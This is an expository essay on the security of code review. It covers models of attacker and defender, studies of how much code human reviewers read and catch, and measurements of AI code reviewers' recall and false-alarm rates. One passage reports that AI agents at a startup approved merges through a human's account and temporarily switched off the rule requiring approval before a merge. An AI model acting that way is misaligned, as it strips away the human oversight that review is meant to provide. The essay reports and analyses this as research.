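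Random audits reduce the attacker's chances on each attempt. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask whether a defender who keeps finding and fixing problems will eventually finish. They model attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Their results apply to code review only by analogy, with flaws in place of attacks.

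The main result requires a fixed list of N flaws and three conditions. In every round, each open flaw must have a probability of at least e of being discovered, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The defender must repair each discovered flaw by the next round, and later changes must not undo the repair.

The chance that a particular flaw is still open after t rounds is then at most (1 − e)^t. The chance that any of the N flaws is still open can't be more than the sum of their separate chances, which is N(1 − e)^t. To get this below some small number d, it is enough to continue for

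ln(N/d) / e

rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 10,000 flaws, e = 0.01 and d = 0.01, that is ln(1,000,000) / 0.01, or about 1,382 rounds. After that many rounds, there is at least a 99% chance that the defender has fixed everything. If a round takes a day, this is nearly four years, and if it takes an hour, it is 58 days.

The number of flaws has little effect on the total. Doubling the flaws to 20,000 adds only about 69 rounds, but halving e doubles the total to about 2,763. The last few flaws take most of the time. After 500 rounds, the expected number still open is at most 66 out of 10,000, and removing them takes most of the remaining 900 or so rounds. By the same arithmetic, Anderson's defender would need more than 1,800 years.

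Repairs that fix a whole family of flaws greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose each round tests one of the 10,000 flaws at random. If each repair fixes only the flaw tested, fixing them all takes about 97,900 rounds on average. If the flaws fall into 100 equal families and each repair fixes a whole family, it takes about 519. If only half of the repairs work, the guarantee still holds with e cut in half, as long as the failed repairs don't break earlier ones.

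Real code breaks the conditions in several ways, most obviously by continuing to grow. Majumdar and Chavan cover this case for AI systems that accept longer and longer inputs. They prove that the defender eventually fixes each flaw, though there may never be a time when all of them are fixed. For example, if developers add one flaw per round and each open flaw has a 1% chance of discovery per round, the number of open flaws settles at around 100, where discoveries keep pace with new flaws. If AI doubles the rate of new flaws and nothing else changes, the number settles at around 200.

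A more serious problem is that some flaws may have no chance of discovery. The formula has e in the denominator, so the number of rounds grows without limit as e approaches zero. Examples include a flaw in old code that nobody re-examines and a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that all of a team's reviewers and tools tend to miss. An attacker who knows about such a gap can aim for it. Majumdar and Chavan show that a mix of discovery methods can make up for one another's gaps, but each flaw needs at least one method that can find it and that the team keeps using.

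Repairs to code don't always last. A later change may undo one, and Sun and colleagues found that coding agents are more likely to write a flaw when similar code elsewhere in the project has it. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every confirmed attack as a permanent test that each new version has to pass, as many software teams already do with ordinary bugs. These tests protect against the return of known flaws, provided that they check for the underlying problem and not just one example of it.

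### When attacking doesn't pay

An attacker may need only a few weeks, even if the defender will eventually find every flaw. So Majumdar and Chavan also ask how good a defender must be to make attacking no longer worthwhile. In this part of their model, the two sides race to find the same flaw. The defender finds it at rate m. If the attacker finds it first, the defender notices the break-in and repairs the flaw at rate μ, so the attacker's access lasts 1/μ on average.

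The attacker earns v for each unit of time inside and pays c for each unit of search effort, which raises the attacker's own discovery rate by r. A small amount of effort a wins the race with a probability of about ra/m. Its expected gain is therefore about vra/(mμ), and its cost is ca. Further effort brings diminishing returns, so if the first bit doesn't pay, none of it does. The attacker gives up when

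m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Deterrence depends on the product of the defender's two rates, so doubling the repair rate deters an attacker as much as doubling the rate of finding flaws. In Majumdar and Chavan's example, v = 4 and r and c are both 1, so the product must reach 4 to deter the attacker. If both of the defender's rates are 1, the attacker wins the race half the time. Doubling both rates stops the attacks. If AI then halved the attacker's cost of searching for flaws, the threshold would rise to 8, and each rate would have to increase by another 41%.

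Deterrence can also cost more than it saves. For one set of made-up prices, the defender's cheapest option was to improve both rates a little. This cut the expected time an attacker spent inside by about 60%, though the defender still lost the race a third of the time.

Security engineer Alex Gaynor had made the underlying point without the mathematics in *The worst truism in information security* (2018). Gaynor rejects the truism "Attackers just need one vulnerability, defenders need to be perfect" and argues that defenders are winning whenever finding and exploiting a flaw undetected costs more than the assets are worth. Defenders can therefore make progress without removing any flaws, by isolating parts of the program, storing less that is worth stealing or watching for intruders. Good monitoring reverses the truism, since an intruder who makes one mistake may alert the defenders.

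Varian had reached a similar conclusion in a short model of an attacker and a defender. If the defender's costs, relative to what it has at stake, are lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep deterring it. If the attacker's are lower, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attacker keeps attacking.

Gaynor is right that one surviving flaw doesn't have to mean defeat. Suppose a planted flaw earns an attacker $10,000 for each week it stays usable, and review has a 72% chance of catching it. If flaws that get through last a year, the attempt is worth about $146,000 on average. If the defenders find and repair them within four weeks, it is worth about $11,000. If the attempt costs $50,000, an attacker would go ahead in the first case but not the second, even though review is equally likely to catch the flaw in both.

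The argument depends on knowing who the attacker is, as Gaynor acknowledges. A team that plans for amateurs but is attacked by Russian military intelligence has badly miscalculated. Some attackers also aren't after money, and an attack can harm the defender and its users far more than it benefits the attacker.

Gaynor's objection also doesn't rule out concentration. The attacker chooses the way in, so the cost that matters is that of the cheapest one. If the same program has a neglected module where review catches only 20% of planted flaws and the rest last four years, an attempt there is worth about $1.7 million, and better review of the rest of the program wouldn't change that figure.

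## How much code people review and what they find in it

The chance that a reviewer catches a planted flaw is coverage times recall. Both are often low for human reviewers. Coverage is also hard to measure, because "reviewed" can mean that someone approved the change, commented on its substance, or read every line with security in mind. Platforms such as GitHub keep good records of approvals and comments but none of careful reading, which a defender needs most.

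### What an approval proves

When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the time and the exact version of the code. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) checked how much these records prove at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than the author to approve each change before it entered the main version of its code.

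Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into that version, excluding routine updates by bots, met the rule. But in 71 (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of who decided which. In September and on 1 October, agents had also temporarily switched off the rule for individual merges, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. They were able to because Manji's account had permission to change the settings.

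The other 192 approvals came from the accounts of two engineers, who answered a short survey about how they review. One had agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checked what the agents had found, and reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". The other came closer to saying they had read everything. The first engineer approved two pull requests on condition that a particular problem was fixed. Both were merged without the fix, because GitHub treats a conditional approval like any other.

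Bashi AI is one small company, and probably few teams have handed over approvals so completely. But its records looked exactly like those of a team in which a second person checks everything, so counting approvals can badly overstate how much code people read. Counting comments can understate it, since a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none.

### Coverage in open-source packages

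The broadest measurement of coverage is now several years old. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) studied the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, the public stores from which programs download their dependencies. It examined each package's last ten updates as of late 2021.

For each update, their software compared the new version with the previous one and traced every changed line back to the commit, or saved change, that introduced it. It then looked for signs that a second person had been involved. Any one of four signs was enough:

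- a review on GitHub
- a pull request that one account opened and another merged
- a commit that one account wrote and another added to the repository
- a mark from a separate review tool

| Registry | Median coverage of an update | Updates with full coverage | Updates with no coverage | Packages with full coverage in every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% | 11.9% |
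| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 0.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% | 3.4% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% | 9.0% |

The remaining 52.5% of updates had partial coverage. These figures are low even though the test was generous. About 40% of the commits that passed did so because a different account had merged or added the change, which doesn't show that anyone read it.

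The software could analyse only 24,944 of the 33,895 updates, mainly because many projects hadn't marked which version of the repository they had released. It also couldn't trace files that were in the published package but missing from the public repository. Such files appeared in 20.1% of updates, and Imtiaz and Williams left them out of the coverage figures. Most seem to have been harmless, such as code generated by a build tool, and some were probably included by accident. But someone who reads only the repository never sees these files, and attackers have exploited that before.

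Updates tended to have either very high or very low review coverage. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that maintainers review outsiders' contributions but often not their own. If so, coverage depends heavily on who the attacker is. A stranger's pull request will probably be reviewed, while someone who has hijacked a maintainer's account, or has become a maintainer as in the xz Utils case, may face no review.

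Updates with high coverage can also contain unreviewed code. About one in ten updates was larger than the median and had coverage above 90% but below 100%. The unreviewed commits were often changes to documentation or settings, or copies of work that someone had reviewed elsewhere. The last few percent hardly matter for accidental flaws, but an attacker could try to put malicious code there.

### Who looks at agents' pull requests

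These figures predate coding agents. Recent studies of agents' work count reviews of pull requests instead of tracing lines of code, so their results aren't directly comparable with these figures.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, 59% were reviewed by AI alone, so only about 16% of all the pull requests had a human reviewer.

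Much of the overall gap comes from differences between projects, which suggests that people aren't neglecting AI-written code in particular. In projects that had both kinds of pull request in the sample, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests in these projects were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% of those on humans' pull requests. Excluding those and other automated commands, agents' pull requests averaged 0.43 human comments and humans' pull requests averaged 0.74. These counts still include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so there were even fewer comments on substance.

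Coverage has probably improved since then. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,860 public projects that used agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. In the typical project, the share for agents was close to zero throughout, so a minority of projects accounted for most of the unreviewed merges.

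But "human review" here includes review by the person who told the agent to write the code. The next table separates that person's reviews from everyone else's. It gives each project equal weight and covers the whole period, including the early months when review was rarer.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
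| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on how one counts the person who ran the agent. If the agent counts as the author, that person is an independent reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than human code. If the agent is only a tool, the same person is checking their own work, and independent review has fallen from 48% to 25%.

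For security, whether to count the person who runs an agent as a reviewer of its code depends on the threat. That person can act as a check on an agent that misbehaves, but they provide no check if they are the attacker or if an attacker has taken over their account.

Projects also skipped review selectively. Those that merged some agent changes without review did so for 69% of changes to tests and 25% of bug fixes. Choosing what to review by apparent risk is a sensible way to look for accidental flaws when attention is limited. It is less safe against planted flaws, because whoever writes the change also influences how risky it looks.

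Even when people review agents' work, they seldom have to step in. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of the merged agent pull requests it examined had needed a reviewer's feedback or code changes by a person. The rest may have been good enough already, or the reviewers may have been inattentive, and it is impossible to tell which from approvals and comments.

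### Getting used to the agent

Reviewers may also become less careful as they see more of an agent's work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. (The rates are low because many reviews end in a comment, without approving or rejecting the change.) Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

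Approvals of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Agents' changes didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust the agents would have approved more often but read just as closely.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because better agent code would give reviewers less to criticise, and comments would fall even if they read every line as carefully as before. Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure code quality, and they acknowledge that the agents were updated during 2025. Also, while 52% of reviewers approved more often over time, 28% approved less often. Comments are a crude measure of effort because they are so short. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up paper, reports that the median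 human comment on a line of agent code is 11 words long.

Agarwal and colleagues see a conflict between this study and their own finding that unreviewed merges became rarer. Both could be right, because a project can start reviewing every agent change while each reviewer looks a little less closely. Coverage would then increase and recall would decrease, so the chance of catching a flaw could rise or fall.

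### How many flaws reviewers find

Researchers can't use project records to measure recall, the share of flaws that reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers missed. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) found 413 changes with flaws among 267,046 review requests in ten open-source projects, about one in 650, but the true total is unknown. To measure recall, researchers have to give reviewers code whose flaws the researchers already know.

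In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security problems. The application had seven known flaws of three common kinds, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and people who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. Some of the apparent difference in skill may therefore have come from how willing people were to report a possible flaw.

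Ordinary reviewers don't usually look for security flaws. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 developers what kinds of issue they focus on in review. Only nine mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where it matters. Once prompted about security, 111 said they always consider it.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested whether the problem is attention or knowledge. They gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to review, without saying that the study was about security. The code belonged to a program for managing employees' holidays and contained one of two randomly assigned flaws. One was SQL injection, a textbook example that many developers have seen. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days, so that the program would pay the employee instead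 of charging them.

After the first review, the researchers announced that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind or where. People who hadn't found it could look again.

| Result | SQL injection | Negative number of days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 | 146 |
| Found it unprompted | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) | 66 (45%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) | 20 (14%) |
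| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) | 60 (41%) |

Both attention and knowledge matter. Nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection flaw found it after the warning, and most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped only 13% of those who had missed the other flaw. Spotting either flaw required no special expertise and no information beyond the changed lines. Years of professional experience made no clear difference. People did better if they reviewed code often or thought about security when writing their own.

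Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested a gentler prompt in a follow-up experiment, *Less is More*. They gave 150 people a 160-line change with two flaws. The code wrote users' private data to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, which experts have long considered unsafe. Some reviewers received no special instructions. The others learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, but not that the code contained any. Two of these groups also had a checklist, one with 22 general items and the other with seven that fitted the change.

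| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the data in the log | Found the unsafe algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking people to think about security made a large difference. The checklists had no statistically detectable additional effect, even though both included an item for each flaw. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, more than half of the people with a checklist missed the data in the log.

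These experiments may understate how well people can review code on their own projects, where they know the code and have more at stake. They may also overstate it, because the changes were short and self-contained and the participants had volunteered for a study of code review. Most importantly, the researchers chose flaws that a reviewer could reasonably be expected to find, and an attacker would have no reason to use only flaws of that kind.

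Multiplying coverage by recall gives a rough estimate of the chance that reviewers catch a planted flaw. In a package with the median coverage of 27%, that chance is about 18% if they notice the flaw as often as they noticed the SQL injection flaw unprompted, and about 6% if they notice it as often as they noticed the negative number of days. These estimates are only an illustration because they combine data from different people and different code, but both are far below the 72% in the earlier example.

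### Long changes and later files

A reviewer's attention also varies within a single change. GitHub and most other review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests in 138 Java projects. Files nearer the top received more comments, even after allowing for factors such as the number of added lines.

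They then ran an experiment to see whether position affects what reviewers find. They gave 106 developers a change with five short files and put one ordinary bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped the two files for roughly half of the developers. One bug was a condition that left out a borderline case, and the odds of finding it were 64% lower when it came last. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding it in the first file would have about a 26% chance in the last. They found no such effect for the other bug, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong case.

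Position can matter a lot, even with only five files, but it doesn't always. Neither bug was a security flaw, and two bugs are too few to show which kinds of bugs position affects.

Each file gets less attention when a change includes more files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed several files. Each extra file lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate held steady, adding 20 files would cut the odds to about a sixth.

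It is less clear how many more bugs get through as a result. Rahman and colleagues found that developers later changed 56.7% of files in first position to fix a bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The difference is small, and alphabetical order could explain some of it, since it partly reflects which folder a file is in and therefore what the file does. Later fixes were least common in pull requests with around ten files and more common in very small and very large ones, which suggests that smaller is not always safer.

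Files with more review comments were also no less likely to need a later fix. Comments may still help, since reviewers may comment most on the files that were most troublesome to begin with. But a large number of comments is poor evidence that reviewers have found the bugs.

Agents make the size problem worse. The median Claude Code change in Kraishan's data was 495 lines, about three times as long as the changes in the experiments by Braz and colleagues. Reviewers who miss a flaw in 140 lines will probably do worse with 495, especially if they have several such changes to review that day.

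### What a warning is worth

An attacker knows what the planted flaw is and where it is, while an ordinary reviewer looks for many kinds of problems at once, such as bugs, missing tests, confusing names and poor design. The warning experiments show that defenders can also concentrate their effort when they know what to look for. In *Less is More*, a short instruction sharply raised recall without adding reviewers or reducing the amount of code.

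The earlier example with four modules (worth 6, 4, 3 and 2 to an attacker) shows how a team might use this. Suppose reviewers read every change and have the same recall as they did with the unsafe algorithm, 21% normally and 61% when the team asks them to focus on security.

| Where reviewers focus on security | Attacker's best target | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Payments | 4.7 |
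| Payments | Login | 3.2 |
| Payments and login | File storage | 2.4 |
| All four modules | Payments | 2.3 |

Focusing review on the two most valuable modules halves the attacker's expected gain, and extending it to the other two adds almost nothing. This only works if the team has judged the modules' values correctly and the attacker can't choose a kind of flaw that reviewers often miss even when they are looking, such as the negative number of days.

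Focusing on security may also lead reviewers to miss other bugs. In the holiday experiment, the researchers had also put an ordinary bug in the code, and 76 people found it in their first review. Nobody found it when looking again after the warning. They had little reason to, since the researchers had asked about security, but the result suggests that a team shouldn't expect one review to catch both kinds of bug equally well.

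The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts, because each participant reviewed only one change. Reviewers may ignore the instruction by their hundredth pull request, especially if nearly all the earlier ones were clean. Teams could give the instruction only for selected changes, or assign the security review to a different person each time.

Reviewers can test code as well as read it. Both engineers Manji surveyed said their reviews had been most useful when they tested a change against something outside it. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although the automated checks had passed. The other mentioned trying boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what a program should accept. Entering a negative number of days would probably have exposed the flaw that 45 of the 66 reviewers never found by reading.

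## What AI reviewers find and what their false alarms cost

An AI reviewer can read every pull request within minutes of its arrival, including those no person would have read. This could bring coverage close to 100%. How many flaws a team then catches depends on the reviewer's recall and on whether people act on its reports, which they may stop doing if too many are false alarms.

### How an AI reviewer works

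Early AI reviewers received the changed lines and returned a list of comments in a single step. Newer ones are agents that can search the repository, open other files and often run code. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's review product, describes the stages of a review.

Suppose a pull request adds a page where customers can download an invoice by typing its number. Several agents read the changed lines and the code around them, each looking for a different kind of problem. One finds no check that the invoice belongs to the customer asking for it. The check could be somewhere else, so the agent searches the repository and finds that similar pages call a shared function that does the check, but the new page doesn't.

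A verification step then tests whether the problem is real. It might trace how the code handles a request from the wrong customer, or run a short test that makes one. The system drops suspicions that fail this step, merges duplicates, ranks the rest by severity and posts each one as a comment on the relevant line. The comment labels the problem as important, a nit (a minor point) or a bug that was there before the change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a version that Anthropic uses on its own coding tool, in which several verifiers vote on each finding and a separate review covers security.

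Agents spend most of this time reading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) recorded what review agents did at each turn, or step. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. The engineers Manji surveyed found testing the most useful part of their own reviews, so agents may be testing too little.

Coverage also depends on the settings. Anthropic's product doesn't automatically review pull requests from forks, the separate copies of a repository in which outside contributors usually work. Someone with write access has to request each review. Teams can set the reviewer to skip certain folders, and it stops when it reaches the monthly spending limit. These settings help control costs, but a team that relies on AI review should check which changes go unreviewed, especially those from outside contributors.

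### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's reviewer automatically reads every pull request inside the company. By October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They wanted it to make a comment only if the expected benefit was greater than the expected cost. In slightly simplified wording, they aim to maximise

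P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug now saves 60 minutes of work later, and checking a comment takes 10 minutes. A false alarm does another 5 minutes' worth of damage by making people trust the tool less. The comment is worth making if its chance of being correct is above

(10 + 5) / (60 + 5)

or about 23%. If the flaw would cost 100 hours instead of one, the same calculation gives 0.25%. A reviewer that follows this formula should keep quiet about a doubtful minor bug but report an equally doubtful security flaw.

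OpenAI favoured precision and accepted somewhat lower recall. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy tool, even if it is technically good. OpenAI makes the opposite choice during training, when the automated checks on a model's code can be oversensitive because no developer has to read their false alarms.

Giving an AI reviewer more context and tools can improve both precision and recall. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI let it search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. But even a reviewer with all the information it can get needs a threshold for how confident it must be before reporting a problem.

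The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written entirely on its own in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues think the reviewer is similarly effective on both, though the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The rate could be lower for AI-written code because the reviewer raises more false alarms on it, or because people who use agents are quicker to dismiss the reviewer's comments.

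OpenAI also varied how much computing the reviewer could use and measured how many known bugs it found. The reviewer still found a large share of the serious bugs when it had a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. With less computing, however, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. A company that cuts the computing it uses for review may therefore lose the most protection on AI-written code, and agents are producing more and more of it.

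### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. Code output per engineer had tripled over the previous year. In one case, the reviewer flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken a service's login checks. The engineer later said they wouldn't have caught the problem on their own.

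The reviewer found problems in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5 problems per change, and in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5. This works out to at least 10 problems per 1,000 lines in the small changes and at most 7.5 in the large ones. The rate may be lower in large changes because they contain more routine code, but the reviewer could also be missing more problems in them.

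Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's results, where about half of the comments led to no change, because the two companies measured different things. An engineer can agree that a comment is correct and still decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. Engineers may also ignore a comment without marking it.

A review took about 20 minutes on average and generally cost $15 to $25, more for large or complex changes. A team can have the reviewer run again each time the author updates the pull request, but pays for each run. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

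In March, Anthropic said that approving a pull request was still a person's decision. By November it was testing a feature that lets Claude approve routine changes under rules the team writes. The feature is part of Claude Ship, whose launch Pogorelec (2026) covered in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page suggests starting in a mode where Claude posts its decisions without approving anything, so that teams can compare them with their own reviewers' decisions. This is good advice, although the comparison wouldn't reveal flaws that both Claude and the reviewers had missed.

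Wang reports that merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later undid fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging evidence about ordinary bugs, but if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone 20% more changes than before. A planted flaw might not show up in these figures, because the team would undo a change only after noticing a problem.

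### Useful comments and missed bugs

None of these figures measures the reviewers' recall on unknown flaws. A reviewer whose comments are 99% correct could have found nearly all of the flaws in the code or only a tenth of them, and the engineers reading the comments could not tell which.

OpenAI's computing experiment measured recall only on bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it couldn't show whether the new reviewer would also miss the bugs the earlier one missed. Trębacz and colleagues also point out that if a reviewer with more time finds something new, someone has to check whether it is right.

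Useful comments can give a misleading impression of how well an AI reviewer finds bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI review systems 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. AI judges classed 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, as useful. A team that judged it by its comments would probably be happy with it, even though it found the known bug in only 8.1% of the pull requests.

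The best systems in the test, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the known bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what to merge.

### How many known bugs the newer models find

Results for newer models are much better. Yang and colleagues built a test from 1,000 pull requests in 98 popular open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people discovered the other half afterwards. The agents could explore the repository but weren't told that there was a bug to find, and they had to rank their comments by severity.

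The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, identified the bug within its highest-ranked comments.

| Comments counted | Bugs that people caught in review | Bugs that people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| Top 3 | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| Top 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Top 10 | 86.0% | 68.6% |

The second column of results is more relevant to security because the original reviewers missed those bugs. An average review cost $2.97 and took 9.8 minutes. That is much less than Anthropic charges, though Anthropic's product uses several agents and a verification step.

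Recall within the top five comments, averaged over both kinds of bug, rose from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% for Opus 5 over about five months. Better models probably explain most of the difference from the results of Pereira and colleagues. GPT-5-mini found about a third of the bugs that had escaped review in both tests, although the match may be partly luck because the systems around the model were different.

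Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows almost directly from how they built the test. Human reviewers had, by definition, caught all of one half of the bugs and none of the other, so adding Opus 5, which finds 64.2% of the second half, brings the total to 82.1%. The real benefit of combining them depends on how many bugs neither would find, and the test doesn't include those bugs.

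The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't recognisable from the changed lines alone. The odds of finding a bug were about 2.6 times higher if it was visible in those lines. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from two large private codebases at one company than on the open-source projects. A smaller share of the private codebases' bugs were visible in the changed lines (22.8%, against 46.1% in the open-source projects), but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the public projects may have been in the models' training data, while the private code can't have been.

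These tests mostly contained ordinary bugs. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports recall of about 80% for security flaws specifically, which remains a useful check. In its October 2024 tests of GPT-4o, detection and repair rates were only about 50%. But the researchers gave the models whole files, many of them short fragments without the rest of the program.

### How often they reject good code

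Every pull request in Pereira's and Yang's tests contained a bug, so neither test could measure how often a reviewer raises an alarm about a clean one. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using more than 700 small programming exercises, each with a correct and a buggy solution. They asked five models, which couldn't run the code, whether each solution met the written requirements. In one version of the test, the models only had to answer yes or no. In others, they also had to explain their answer, or explain it and fix any problem they reported.

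The table gives the results for three of the models on HumanEval, one of the three sets of exercises.

| Model | Task | Correct code rejected | Buggy code accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answer only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | Answer and explain | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Answer, explain and fix | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Answer only | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Answer and explain | 34.1% | 1.2% |
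| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Answer, explain and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Answer only | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Answer and explain | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Answer, explain and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

When asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o caught the last few bugs it had been missing but rejected almost three quarters of the correct programs. The other two models changed in the same direction, but less. Nearly half of the explanations for wrong rejections described a logic error that wasn't there, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had made up.

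These models are old, and an agent that can run code should do better. Jin and Chen suggest testing a proposed fix by running both the original code and the fixed version to see whether the fix makes any difference. Agentic reviewers with a verification step do something similar.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026), a newer comparison by the makers of a competing review tool, still shows a sharp trade-off between recall and precision. It scored several reviewers against a list of known review comments. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, found 23–29% of the listed problems (recall), but only 7–8% of its comments matched the list (precision). With Claude Opus 4.8, recall fell to 13% and precision rose to 16%. OpenAI's Codex made few comments, with a recall of 5% and a precision of 28%.

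The precision figures are probably too low, because a comment about a real problem counts as wrong if the problem isn't on the list. Anthropic's figure of under 1% incorrect probably overstates precision. Estimates for broadly similar tools range from 7% to more than 99%, depending mainly on who decides what counts as a false alarm.

### Ten planted flaws in 100,000 changes

Precision also depends on how common flaws are. In Jin and Chen's test, half of the programs were buggy. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet's error rates for simple answers, 79% of its rejections would be correct in such a mixture. If only one program in 100 were buggy and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 4% of its rejections would be correct.

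Planted flaws are surely much rarer than that. Suppose a large company merges 100,000 changes in a year, and ten of them contain a planted flaw. An AI reviewer examines every change, catches 80% of the planted flaws, and wrongly raises a security alarm on 1% of the clean changes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a planted flaw | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean changes | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |
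| Total | 1,008 | 98,992 | 100,000 |

The reviewer catches eight of the ten flaws, but fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Someone who checks them in random order will go through about 125 false alarms for every real one. For half of its alarms to be correct, the reviewer could wrongly flag no more than about one in 12,500 clean changes.

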